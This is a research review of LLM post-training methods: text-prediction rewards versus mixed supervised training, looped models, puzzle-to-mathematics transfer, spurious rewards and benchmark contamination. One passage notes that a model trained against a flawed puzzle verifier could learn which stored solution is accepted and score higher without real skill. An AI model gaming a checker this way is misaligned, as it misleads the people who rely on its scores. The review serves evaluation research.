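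This reward favours what people typically write over what is true. Suppose that, at some point in a text, 70% of authors repeat a popular misconception and 30% state the fact. A model that assigns those same probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.61 nats. If a thought works out the truth and moves the model to 0.05 for the misconception and 0.95 for the fact, the cross-entropy rises to 2.11, so the correct thought lowers the reward by 1.50 on average. A thought such as "most people get this wrong, and this author probably will too" would earn much more reward.

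*RLP* includes a harmless example of this kind of reasoning, in a sample thought about a news report on a competition for schoolchildren to make Christmas ornaments. The model identifies the article as explaining the rules, predicts that the next sentence will probably add a detail such as what the winners receive, and concludes that the tone should stay neutral. This reasoning is sensible, and it is about how news reports usually go.

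The reply to this argument is that predicting an expert's text can require an expert's reasoning. A proof leaves out steps that the reader has to supply, and a model that can supply them will predict the next line better. Zelikman and colleagues' results support this, since they found that thoughts help most with theorem names and steps in a proof. Predicting a text can even take more reasoning than writing it. A researcher may report the result of a month-long experiment in one sentence, and to predict that result, a model would have to work it out without the experiment. Present models are so far from optimal prediction that they could improve a great deal before the ceiling mattered in such cases.

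In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small models to multiply up to 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. Some training examples gave only the final product, and others included the running product after every number. When 25% of the examples showed the working, the model learned to show its working 25% of the time. It was always right when it showed its working and guessed when it didn't, so its sampled answers were right 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of the time. When it always chose its most likely response, it left out the working and did no better than chance. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers quickly raised accuracy to 100%, because responses that showed the working were rewarded more often and so became more common.

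Ordinary next-token training thus taught the model to write out reasoning only as often as it appeared in the text. A reward for useful thoughts should avoid this limit. The product is correct even in the short examples, so a thought that works it out would raise the real token's probability from 0.5 to nearly 1 and earn a reward of about ln 2, or 0.69. Tsilivis and colleagues rewarded only correctness, so this remains a prediction. Thinking cannot overcome the second limit, which is how often the text is right. If a quarter of the examples had ended in the wrong product, the best thoughts would leave the model 75% sure of the right one.

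Text by careful authors has fewer mistakes, and training on it may be enough in mathematics or science. It helps less with fiction, where mistakes aren't the problem. A graded reward, whether it covers one token or the perplexity of a whole chapter, still gives the model credit for predicting what the author wrote, as exact matching does.

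## Comparing text-prediction rewards with supervised training on the same text

Ordinary next-token training also teaches a model to predict what an author wrote, and it needs no rollouts. A text-prediction reward is worth the extra computation only if it teaches something that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same text does not.

*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the University of Science and Technology of China, tested whether text-prediction rewards work better than supervised training on the same text. It looked at five earlier methods that use such rewards. The papers introducing four of them compared the methods with supervised training on plain text alone, and the RLPT paper made no such comparison. *RLP*'s baseline at matched computation also used plain text.

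Supervised training on plain text alone is a weak baseline because the model can lose the habit of reasoning before it answers. This probably happened to Dong and colleagues' supervised baseline. The Shanghai team's alternative, mixed SFT, trains on plain text and examples of reasoning at the same time.

### Five ways to use the same solutions

The team started with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 30-billion-parameter model that had only had pre-training. They took two sets of training examples from the problems on a mathematics forum:

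- 421,000 worked solutions (about 530 million tokens), which give a derivation but not the thinking that led to it.
- 152,000 reasoning traces (about 1.95 billion tokens). DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote these long chains of thought, and the team kept only those that ended in the correct answer.

They then compared five strategies:

1. Reasoning SFT trains on the traces alone.
2. Sequential SFT trains on the solutions and then on the traces.
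3. Mixed SFT trains on both in a single stage.
4. Next-token reasoning takes the Reasoning SFT model and trains it on the solutions with RPT's prefix-matching reward.
5. Next-segment reasoning takes the same model and trains it to predict whole sentences of the solutions, as RLPT does, with a 120-billion-parameter model as the grader.

Every model then went through the same RLVR stage, on mathematics problems with answer keys. The mathematics columns are averages over six competition benchmarks:

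| Strategy | Mathematics before RLVR | Mathematics after RLVR | GPQA Diamond after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning SFT | 48.9 | 59.0 | 56.9 |
| Sequential SFT | 48.5 | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| Next-token reasoning | 50.8 | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Next-segment reasoning | 51.2 | 63.6 | 56.3 |
| Mixed SFT | 24.6 | 67.4 | 61.0 |

Mixed SFT finished 3.1 points ahead of next-token reasoning in mathematics. Each of the reward methods used more than 60 times as many GPU-hours as SFT on the same solutions. (This leaves out the RLVR stage, which all five strategies shared.)

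The lead comes mostly from three of the six benchmarks. Mixed SFT was 4.4 to 7.5 points ahead on two years of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament and on a set of Olympiad-style problems, but at most 1.4 points ahead on the three AIME competitions. The paper reports one score per strategy, without repeated training runs, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the difference in resources used is far too large to be due to chance.

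The rewards did improve the model. Both methods finished about 5 points above Reasoning SFT, which never used the solutions. Sequential SFT finished 7 points below Reasoning SFT, even though it trained on the same traces plus all the solutions. If the team had tested only Sequential SFT, the rewards would have looked about 12 points better than supervised training.

The team says Sequential SFT scored low because training on the traces overwrote what the model had learned from the solutions. They tested this after RLVR by giving both models 100 problems from the solutions set. Mixed SFT solved 68.6% and Sequential SFT 59.2%. But Sequential SFT was even further behind on the benchmarks, which neither model had trained on, so the result may only show that it was a weaker model. Forgetting also can't explain why Sequential SFT did worse than a model that had never seen the solutions.

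### Why the scores before RLVR misled

Before RLVR, the mixed model scored only about half as high as any of the others. A team that chose its training method at that point would have rejected the one that scored highest after RLVR.

The low score comes from a conflict between the formats of the two kinds of example. A reasoning trace has a marked thinking section followed by an answer in a standard form, while a worked solution starts with the derivation. After training on both, the model sometimes skipped the thinking section and sometimes opened several in one response.

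In Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiment, small models computed the product of a list of +1s and −1s, and showed their working about as often as the training examples did. Traces make up 27% of the examples in the Shanghai team's mix. If the mixed model reasoned at length in 27% of its responses and, like the Reasoning SFT model, got 48.9% of those right, it would need to get only 16% of the others right to reach its overall score of 24.6%. By this rough estimate, the model could score that low without having lost any mathematical ability.

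RLVR then corrected the format, because responses with proper reasoning earned rewards more often. The share of responses in the required format rose quickly, and accuracy rose with it. Tsilivis and colleagues report the same pattern in Llama models that they first trained on a mix of short and long solutions to mathematics problems.

Other experiments also show that scores before reinforcement learning don't reliably predict scores after it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one group of Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Repeating the same SFT examples many times, or choosing the shortest ones, could raise the score after SFT but still lead to a worse model after reinforcement learning.

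Kang and colleagues recommend two better predictors: the model's loss on reasoning examples it hasn't seen, and how many problems it solves at least once in many attempts. The second would also have given a wrong prediction for mixed SFT. Before RLVR, with 32 attempts per problem, the mixed model solved an average of 62% of the mathematics problems at least once, while the other four models solved 78% to 83%.

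Loss may be more dependable because it measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of how the model formats its answers. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that pre-training loss predicted chess models' performance after reinforcement learning well, and saw a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter mathematics model. Models with more pre-training also improved faster during reinforcement learning. This fits the Shanghai result, since ordinary training on more text can prepare a model for RLVR even when its scores right after that training are poor.

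### What the rewarded models learned

The Shanghai team also looked at why next-token reasoning did not do better. They had trained the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, assuming that these needed reasoning. To check this assumption, they tested the model on a sample of 2,048 of those tokens at several points in training.

The model's accuracy on the supposedly hard tokens stayed at about 48% without reasoning and rose from 29% to 55% with reasoning. Nearly half of these tokens therefore needed no written reasoning, and by the end, reasoning raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

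The chains of thought also became shorter and more alike, until the model was using a few templates to complete the local phrase. In one example, a solution about the digits of 17²⁰¹⁰ breaks off just after the step number "4." The model predicts "Compute", which earns the reward whether or not the model can work out the digits.

Next-segment reasoning had a similar weakness. In the paper's example, the text breaks off after "3(*z* − *x*)² = 32", and the model divides both sides by 3. The step is correct, but the text's author had already done the difficult part by finding an approach that led to this equation. A model solving the problem from the beginning would have to find that approach itself.

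The team then tried to prevent the collapse. They randomly dropped groups of rollouts with many successes, keeping 70% of the groups in which half the rollouts were correct and 10% of those in which all were correct. They also reduced positive advantages by a quarter whenever the model's outputs became too predictable. Responses stayed varied and about 640 tokens long, but longer reasoning helps little if the next word depends only on the last few words. The model did slightly worse on all nine benchmarks after RLVR, and its mathematics average fell from 64.2 to 62.9, so the loss of variety does not explain the method's poor results.

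A stricter filter might have selected tokens that needed more thought. Predicting directly, Dong and colleagues' starting model got 41.6% of their easy tokens and 20.4% of their hard tokens right, so the Shanghai team's tokens look closer to the easy group. But choosing more uncertain tokens can make training collapse, as happened when PretrainZero trained on high-entropy tokens from Wikipedia.

### How much of the text each method used

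Mixed SFT trained on every token of the solutions, while the reward methods used only a small part of them. In the 160 steps covered by the cost comparison, next-token reasoning trained on predicting at most 655,000 tokens, about 0.1% of the text, and next-segment reasoning trained on at most 41,000 sentences, fewer than one for every ten solutions. Mixed SFT might have done better simply because it trained on more text.

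To address this, the team added a reward stage between mixed SFT and RLVR, when the model had already trained on all the solutions:

| Training before RLVR | Mathematics after RLVR | GPQA Diamond after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed SFT | 67.4 | 61.0 |
| Mixed SFT, then next-token reasoning | 66.3 | 56.4 |
| Mixed SFT, then next-segment reasoning | 66.2 | 56.4 |

The extra stage did not help, so the reward seems redundant when a model can be trained on the whole collection with supervision. But the experiment doesn't show which method teaches a model more from a given amount of text. Testing this would require a supervised model trained only on the tokens or sentences that the rewarded models had practised. Such a model might learn very little from 655,000 tokens. If so, the reward could still be useful in a field where good text is harder to get than computation.

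The team believes that mixed SFT gives the model broader mathematical knowledge, which RLVR then brings out, but the results over many attempts do little to support this. After RLVR, the mixed model and the next-token reasoning model solved exactly the same share of problems at least once in 32 attempts on five of the six mathematics benchmarks. (The mixed model's score on the sixth, 70.42%, must be an error, because no whole number of problems out of 30 gives that percentage.) The mixed model gave correct answers more consistently, but it doesn't seem to have solved problems that the other model couldn't.

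### LoopRPT's controls

An experiment from March 2026 found that continued next-token training did not reproduce the gains from a prediction reward. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used Ouro, a looped language model, which runs the same layers several times (here, up to four) before it predicts each token. This lets it do extra computation on a difficult token without generating extra text.

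LoopRPT rewards the model for predicting the real next token well after few loops. After *k* loops, the reward is

$$R(k) = \ln P_{\text{model}}^{(k)}(x_t) - \ln P_{\text{copy}}(x_t) - \lambda\,(k - k_{\text{copy}})$$

The copy is an older version of the model, as in *RLP*. It uses *k*_copy loops, and λ is a small penalty for each extra loop. Suppose the copy gives the real token a probability of 0.2 after three loops, and the model gives it 0.4 after two. With λ = 0.02, the reward is ln 2 + 0.02, or about 0.71.

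Tang and colleagues trained two sizes of Ouro on the OmniMATH problems that Dong and colleagues had used. For comparison, they gave the same models ordinary next-token training on the same data for the same number of steps:

| Benchmark and model size | Before | Continued next-token training | LoopRPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.4 billion | 78.17 | 77.63 | 78.92 |
| GSM8K, 2.6 billion | 81.76 | 82.41 | 85.36 |
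| MATH-500, 1.4 billion | 20.60 | 29.40 | 37.00 |
| MATH-500, 2.6 billion | 43.00 | 43.20 | 43.50 |
| MBPP+ (code), 1.4 billion | 60.85 | 62.17 | 63.76 |
| MBPP+ (code), 2.6 billion | 64.81 | 63.76 | 65.08 |

LoopRPT scored best in every row, though often by only a point or two. The large gain on MATH-500 is doubtful. Before training, the smaller model scored 20.6% there but 71.7% on the full set of 5,000 problems from the same source. Such a wide gap probably comes from how answers were extracted from the model's output. On the full set, LoopRPT raised the score by 4.5 points, but Tang and colleagues give no figure for continued next-token training there.

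LoopRPT describes these controls as compute-matched, but only the number of steps was equal. LoopRPT training took about two hours for the smaller model and four for the larger, while continued next-token training took 1.1 and 2.1 hours on the same hardware. In the same time, the supervised models could have trained for nearly twice as many steps.

LoopRPT also includes supervised training of its own. One part of its objective uses the reward to teach the model when to stop looping. Another part is ordinary next-token training on high-entropy tokens, with extra weight on the loops that earned higher rewards. Tang and colleagues removed these parts separately and measured the smaller model's accuracy at predicting tokens, averaged over three levels of difficulty:

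| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 55.2 |
| Continued next-token training | 55.2 |
| LoopRPT | 55.9 |
| LoopRPT without the part that teaches when to stop | 55.5 |
| LoopRPT without the weighted next-token training | 55.2 |

Without its supervised part, LoopRPT did no better than the untrained model, though that version also lacked a small bonus for keeping the number of loops varied. The differences are small, but they suggest that the reward helps mainly by directing supervised training to the most useful loops. LoopRPT is therefore better evidence for combining the two kinds of training than for replacing supervision with rewards.

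The two studies' results are compatible because their settings differ so much. Tang and colleagues' supervised baseline used plain text without reasoning traces, and they tested their models without a later RLVR stage. Their models were much smaller, and they had about 4,400 problems, while the Shanghai team had 421,000 solutions. Neither study tested mixed SFT on a looped model.

### Using mixed training without answer keys

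The Shanghai team used answer keys twice for Mixed SFT, first to filter the reasoning traces and again to give rewards in the RLVR stage. Fields without ground truth have no such keys, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them.

The traces may not need to be filtered for correctness. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning works about equally well whether or not the long traces used for SFT were correct. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), SFT on eight corrupted examples followed by GRPO led to 69.3% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for GRPO alone. Both results suggest that the traces mainly teach a model how to set out its reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can then correct the reasoning itself. In a field such as law, a strong model's unchecked reasoning might therefore be good enough for the supervised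 stage.

The RLVR stage is harder to replace. Without it, mixed SFT had the worst mathematics score of the five strategies, and both reward methods scored about twice as high. A developer could mix legal or medical text with reasoning traces and then run RLVR on mathematics problems to restore the answer format. The model might retain what it learned from the legal or medical text, but the Shanghai team didn't test this because all their training text was mathematical. They also tried only one ratio of solutions to traces. The Hugging Face discussion page for *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* has no replies or replications.

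## Transfer from manufactured tasks to mathematics, science and code

The Shanghai team trained its models on mathematics and tested them mostly on mathematics. It is harder to make training on generated puzzles useful, because few people need a model that solves Sudoku. Developers hope the training also improves other work. Mathematics, science and programming are good fields for testing whether it does, because their tests have answer keys.

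Training on one task can improve a model's performance on similar tasks without improving it on less similar ones. After practising on Sudokus, a model might do better on a Sudoku it hasn't seen, on another number-grid puzzle, on a different kind of puzzle such as route-finding, or even on a benchmark unrelated to the generator.

### New instances and new puzzles of the same kind

Models improve most on the kinds of puzzle they were trained on. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on about 16,000 puzzles from 27 generators. On new puzzles from the same generators, the model's accuracy rose from 2.8% to 44.4%. Learning to present answers properly, which base models often fail to do, probably explains only a small part of the gain, because Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored just 9.0%. The team started with 35 generators but dropped eight, including Minesweeper,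 because the model's training accuracy on them stayed at zero even when the puzzles were made easier.

Scores on a generator's own puzzles also depend on its verifier. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that for two of the 36 puzzle families in *Enigmata* (2025), the verifier accepted only one stored solution although others were valid. A model trained against such a verifier could learn which solution the generator tends to store, and so score higher on the test without getting better at the puzzle.

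Stojanovski and colleagues tested the next distance. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one Reasoning Gym category, then tested it on a task from the same category that they had left out:

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Algorithms | 52.3 | 59.7 |
| Arithmetic | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| Cognition | 40.3 | 42.3 |
| Games | 0.0 | 3.3 |

All five scores rose, but each test had only 50 problems, and the model attempted each problem three times. The gain in cognition therefore amounts to three more correct answers out of 150, and the gain in games to five. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the games result shows training creating an entirely new ability, but five more correct answers are weak evidence for that.

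### From one kind of puzzle to another

In a second experiment, they trained the same model on one category and tested it on others. A dash means that they report no score for that pair:

| Tested on | Before | After algorithms | After algebra | After logic | After games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 | – | – | 45.6 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 | – | – | 6.8 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 45.2 | 46.1 | – | – |
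| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | – | 20.7 | 16.4 | – |
| Games | 8.4 | – | 9.2 | 7.6 | – |
| ARC | 6.5 | – | 4.2 | – | 4.3 |

Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score by 29.1 points and the geometry score by 22.3. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that skill at following procedures carries over to mathematics.

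The model trained on games may have learned something much simpler than algebra, such as how to present an answer. Its algebra score rose by 21.8 points even though its reward stopped rising early in training. Training gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 0.2 for the right format, and the researchers attribute the first jump in reward to the format. The table counts only correct answers, but a checker normally marks a response wrong when it can't find the answer. The untrained model's geometry score of 0.8% also looks like a formatting problem, because the same model solves 48.5% of the problems in MATH, a large set of competition problems.

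Format can't be the whole explanation, though, or every row would have improved. After training on either algebra or games, scores fell by about 2 points on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids.

### Mathematics benchmarks

Stojanovski and colleagues then trained two 3-billion-parameter models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles and gave them two established tests:

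| Model and test | Before | After | Standard error of each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 45.1 | 46.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77.1 | 77.6 | 1.2 |

Only Qwen's gain of 9.7 points on MATH is clearly more than noise. Both gains on GSM8K are smaller than the standard error of a single score, and Llama's gain of 1.1 points on MATH is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.9.

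The prompts also differed, with eight worked examples for GSM8K and none for MATH. The only large gain came from a prompt without worked examples. Such examples show how to reason and how to set out the answer, so they may already provide much of what training would otherwise teach.

Liu and colleagues also tested their puzzle-trained models on mathematics:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
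|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.3 | 64.6 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.3 | 76.4 | 52.5 |
| Base trained on puzzles, 7B | 10.0 | 71.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 4.5 | 68.6 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 10.0 | 82.2 | 57.5 |
| Base trained on puzzles, 32B | 19.6 | 82.0 | 57.5 |

Training on puzzles, without any mathematics problems, raised scores by up to 25 points over the base models, which are a weak baseline. Compared with Qwen's instruction-tuned versions, the puzzle-trained models scored higher on AIME but about the same or lower on MATH-500 and AMC. Any competent training in how to answer questions might have produced much of the gain on those two tests.

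A better test is whether puzzles add anything to ordinary training data. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base on mathematics and programming problems, and trained another copy on the same mix with 17,000 puzzles added. Both runs had the same number of steps:

| Test | Without puzzles | With puzzles | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (logic) | 18.5 | 28.6 | 10.1 |
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 58.6 | 65.0 | 6.4 |
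| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2 | 57.5 | 2.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.5 | 35.8 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 | 1.2 |

The gains are smaller on benchmarks that are less like the training puzzles. Liu and colleagues chose many of their puzzle types from logic benchmarks, including BBEH and KOR-Bench, so the first two rows measure transfer to puzzles of the same kind. The other three gains are small enough to be partly luck, since the paper reports only one run of each mix. The gain on AIME is less than half a problem out of 30.

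Even equal scores would count in favour of the puzzles, because they made up 28% of the second mix. If the trainer drew from it evenly, that model had 28% less practice at mathematics and programming. In a smaller experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on half puzzles and half other problems did about as well in mathematics as one trained on mathematics alone.

*Enigmata* reports similar results for a much larger model, ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking, which has 200 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them for each token. Adding Enigmata's puzzles to the model's training improved its scores on AIME and GPQA Diamond.

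### Puzzles or passages for a saturated model

ProRL-1.5B-v2, the small model that had used up most of its checkable tasks, is a harder test, because after so much reinforcement learning it had little left to learn about presenting an answer. Lu and colleagues continued its training for another 1,100 GPU-hours in two ways and measured the gain in points:

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
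|---|---|---|---|
| The old data | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| The old data with Golden Goose's gap questions | 2.71 | 2.12 | 3.48 |

Lu and colleagues also tested the version of this model that Zeng and colleagues had trained on RLVE's 400 puzzle environments with a similar amount of computation. It gained only 0.62 points in science. They describe the puzzles as highly effective in mathematics and less so in programming. RLVE's own six-benchmark average did not reveal the weak result in science because it included no science test.

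Lu and colleagues work at Nvidia, which also trained ProRL-1.5B-v2, and were comparing their own method with a competitor's. Their result for mathematics favours the competitor, which makes the comparison more believable. But the runs differed in more than the new tasks, because one added the gap questions to the old data and the other replaced that data with RLVE's puzzles.

The science score is the least certain of the three because it comes from GPQA Diamond alone, where 3.48 points is about seven questions. That test is also multiple choice, like the gap questions.

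Still, the difference between passages and puzzles makes sense, because many of the gap questions come from university textbooks, which cover subjects such as chemistry that the generated puzzles don't. Puzzles might help a model reason about facts it already has, which could be why they raised the science score of Liu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters probably has fewer such facts. Nobody has tested this explanation by training both sizes on the same puzzles.

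Lu and colleagues also claim transfer in the other direction, from passages to puzzles. Adding gap questions to the training of the larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct raised its average on Reasoning Gym from 80.10% to 81.28%. But more training on the old data raised it to 81.06%, so the gap questions account for only about 0.2 points.

### Training on one domain and testing on six

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, measured transfer between six domains. They built Guru, a dataset of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation (working out what a program does without running it). They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-32B-Base, each on 3,000 problems from a single domain.

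Mathematics, programming and science scores improved whichever domain the model had trained on. Scores in logic, simulation and tables barely improved unless the model had trained on that domain. This pattern held for both model sizes. A seventh copy, trained on all 18,000 problems, did about as well as or better than the specialist in each domain, but it had seen six times as many problems.

Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pre-training, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring that knowledge out. They had seen few logic puzzles, so they had to learn to solve those during reinforcement learning.

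Difficulty could explain the same pattern. Within mathematics and programming, training on other domains helped much more on the easier tests, such as MATH-500 and the programming test HumanEval, than on AIME and LiveCodeBench. The tests that gained least from other domains also had the lowest starting scores. The team did not measure how much of each domain was in the pre-training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

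Harder training problems can also reduce transfer. Training only on difficult mathematics, instead of a mix, raised AIME 2024 scores from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered HumanEval scores from 82.3% to 73.1%. A developer who checked only mathematics scores would miss the decline in programming.

In the full results, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Guru scored 39.4% on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Five other models, which other teams had trained mainly on mathematics or science questions, scored between 0.07% and 1.16%. This gap may not show a failure of transfer. The test gives partial credit, so even a randomly filled grid should usually earn something, and scores this close to zero suggest that the checker could not read most of the answers. The Guru model had learned the required answer format by training on zebra puzzles.

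### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether such gains depend on rewarding correct answers. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pre-trained heavily on mathematics. Deciding each reward by coin toss still raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer in the right format raised it by 13.8. The conference version of the paper reports a gain of 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers.

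This is surprising because a coin toss is equally likely to reward any response, so increases and decreases in a response's probability should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In a typical setting, a token gets no further push upward once its probability has grown by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it only at 1.08, and probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit never applies to it. Random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes solving problems in the style of a computer program.

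*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account, arguing that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that the same line of work calculates that the clipping bias is too small to matter and finds gains in models outside the Qwen family.

A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards push Qwen2.5 models towards recalling memorized answers. In support of this, the random-reward gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025, and only correct rewards gave stable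 gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. The review considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

The starting score was also probably too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that Qwen's base models do much worse when the official chat template surrounds the question. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the original study, reports a claim that Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have started at 64.3%, not 49.4%. If so, the gain from random rewards falls to 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards to 14.2. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later report by the original study's team, finds that a meaningless prompt could raise the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt without any training.

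Random rewards don't help every model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse. *Reasoning Gym* reports a similar difference on MATH, where Qwen gained 9.7 points and Llama gained 1.1. A gain on one Qwen model is therefore weak evidence of transfer, though the puzzles may still have contributed to Qwen's gain. *Reasoning Gym* used a smaller, instruction-tuned Qwen model, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained very little from reinforcement learning in *Reasoning or Memorization?*.

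### Two tokens that do the work of training

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid et al., October 2026) showed that fixing the first two tokens of a response can match much of the effect of reinforcement learning. When Olmo-3-7B, a base model with published training data, was made to begin every response with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. Opening with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%.

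Wang and colleagues found these cues without needing answer keys. They listed 20 openings that the model was already likely to write. For each opening, they sampled 16 responses that began with it to each of 30 mathematics problems, then picked the opening whose responses agreed with one another most often.

Reinforcement learning seems to find the same cues. In the team's own runs, it raised the probability of opening with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and of opening with "Alright" from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The trained and untrained models' predictions differed most over the first two tokens and were mostly similar after that, given the same preceding text. When the untrained Olmo model continued an opening written by the trained one, it was about as accurate as the trained model.

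Length alone doesn't explain the improvement. The "Okay" opening increased Olmo's average response length from 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but with some other openings, responses were twice as long and scores were lower than with no cue.

The cue works because of the model's earlier training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the later part of Olmo's pre-training data. Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout a portion of that data and retrained the model. When responses were made to open with "Chicken", this model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model retrained on the unedited text.

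This matters for transfer because a cue can help in several domains at once. The team chose Olmo's cue using mathematics problems, but the cue also raised the model's HumanEval programming score, with no further training in either subject. Puzzle training could work the same way. If opening with "Okay" leads to better Sudoku solutions, GRPO will make that opening more common, and mathematics scores will rise too. The model would then have transferred a habit of careful reasoning from pre-training rather than anything specific to Sudoku.

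The explanation fits some experiments much better than others. Wang and colleagues studied base models trained directly with reinforcement learning, as Liu's and Cheng's were. They found no working cue for Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-14B's cue didn't improve its programming. ProRL-1.5B-v2 had been through so much reinforcement learning that it should already have been using its best openings, and further training on the old data barely helped it. It is therefore hard to attribute the extra gains from Golden Goose's questions to better openings.

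### Whether training can add something new

Giving the untrained model many attempts is one way to check whether training added new abilities. If the untrained model solves a problem at least once in 64 tries, reinforcement learning may only have made an existing solution more common. Cheng and colleagues found that on AIME 2024, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts. It did not catch up on zebra puzzles, and the untrained 32-billion-parameter model did not catch up on either test. The zebra result again depends partly on whether the untrained model could write its answer in a readable form. Cheng and colleagues also warn that these comparisons change with the sampling settings.

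Chess allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can control everything a model is trained on and check every move. Shen and colleagues pre-trained small models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made correct moves that the model already preferred more likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes did the same for correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. The models became more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts hardly changed for the larger models.

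If a model finds a move once in 1,000 attempts, the move has less than a 2% chance of appearing in 16 attempts, but a long training run may produce it often enough to reward it. So the line between bringing out an ability and teaching a new one depends partly on how many attempts the researcher allows. For a developer, it is more useful to know whether a cheaper method would have produced the same improvement.

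### The controls that a transfer claim needs

The easiest control is to score the model fairly before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given worked examples or asked to reason in its prompt. For a base model, researchers should now also search for a good opening. Reporting separately how many answers the checker couldn't read would help, since the geometry and zebra-puzzle scores are hard to interpret without that number.

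A second control is to train another copy of the model on the same puzzles for the same number of steps, but with random rewards. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards added 29.1 points and random rewards added 21.4, so only the 7.7-point difference reflects learning from right answers. The control has to use the same prompts, because prompts affect the result even when the reward carries no information. When *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, the outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string.

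To learn whether manufactured tasks are worth adding to existing data, a developer needs a comparison that neither control provides, such as Liu and colleagues' two mixes or Lu and colleagues' continued training on old problems. Ideally, the comparison would also include a run on an equal number of new mathematics or science problems in the usual formats.

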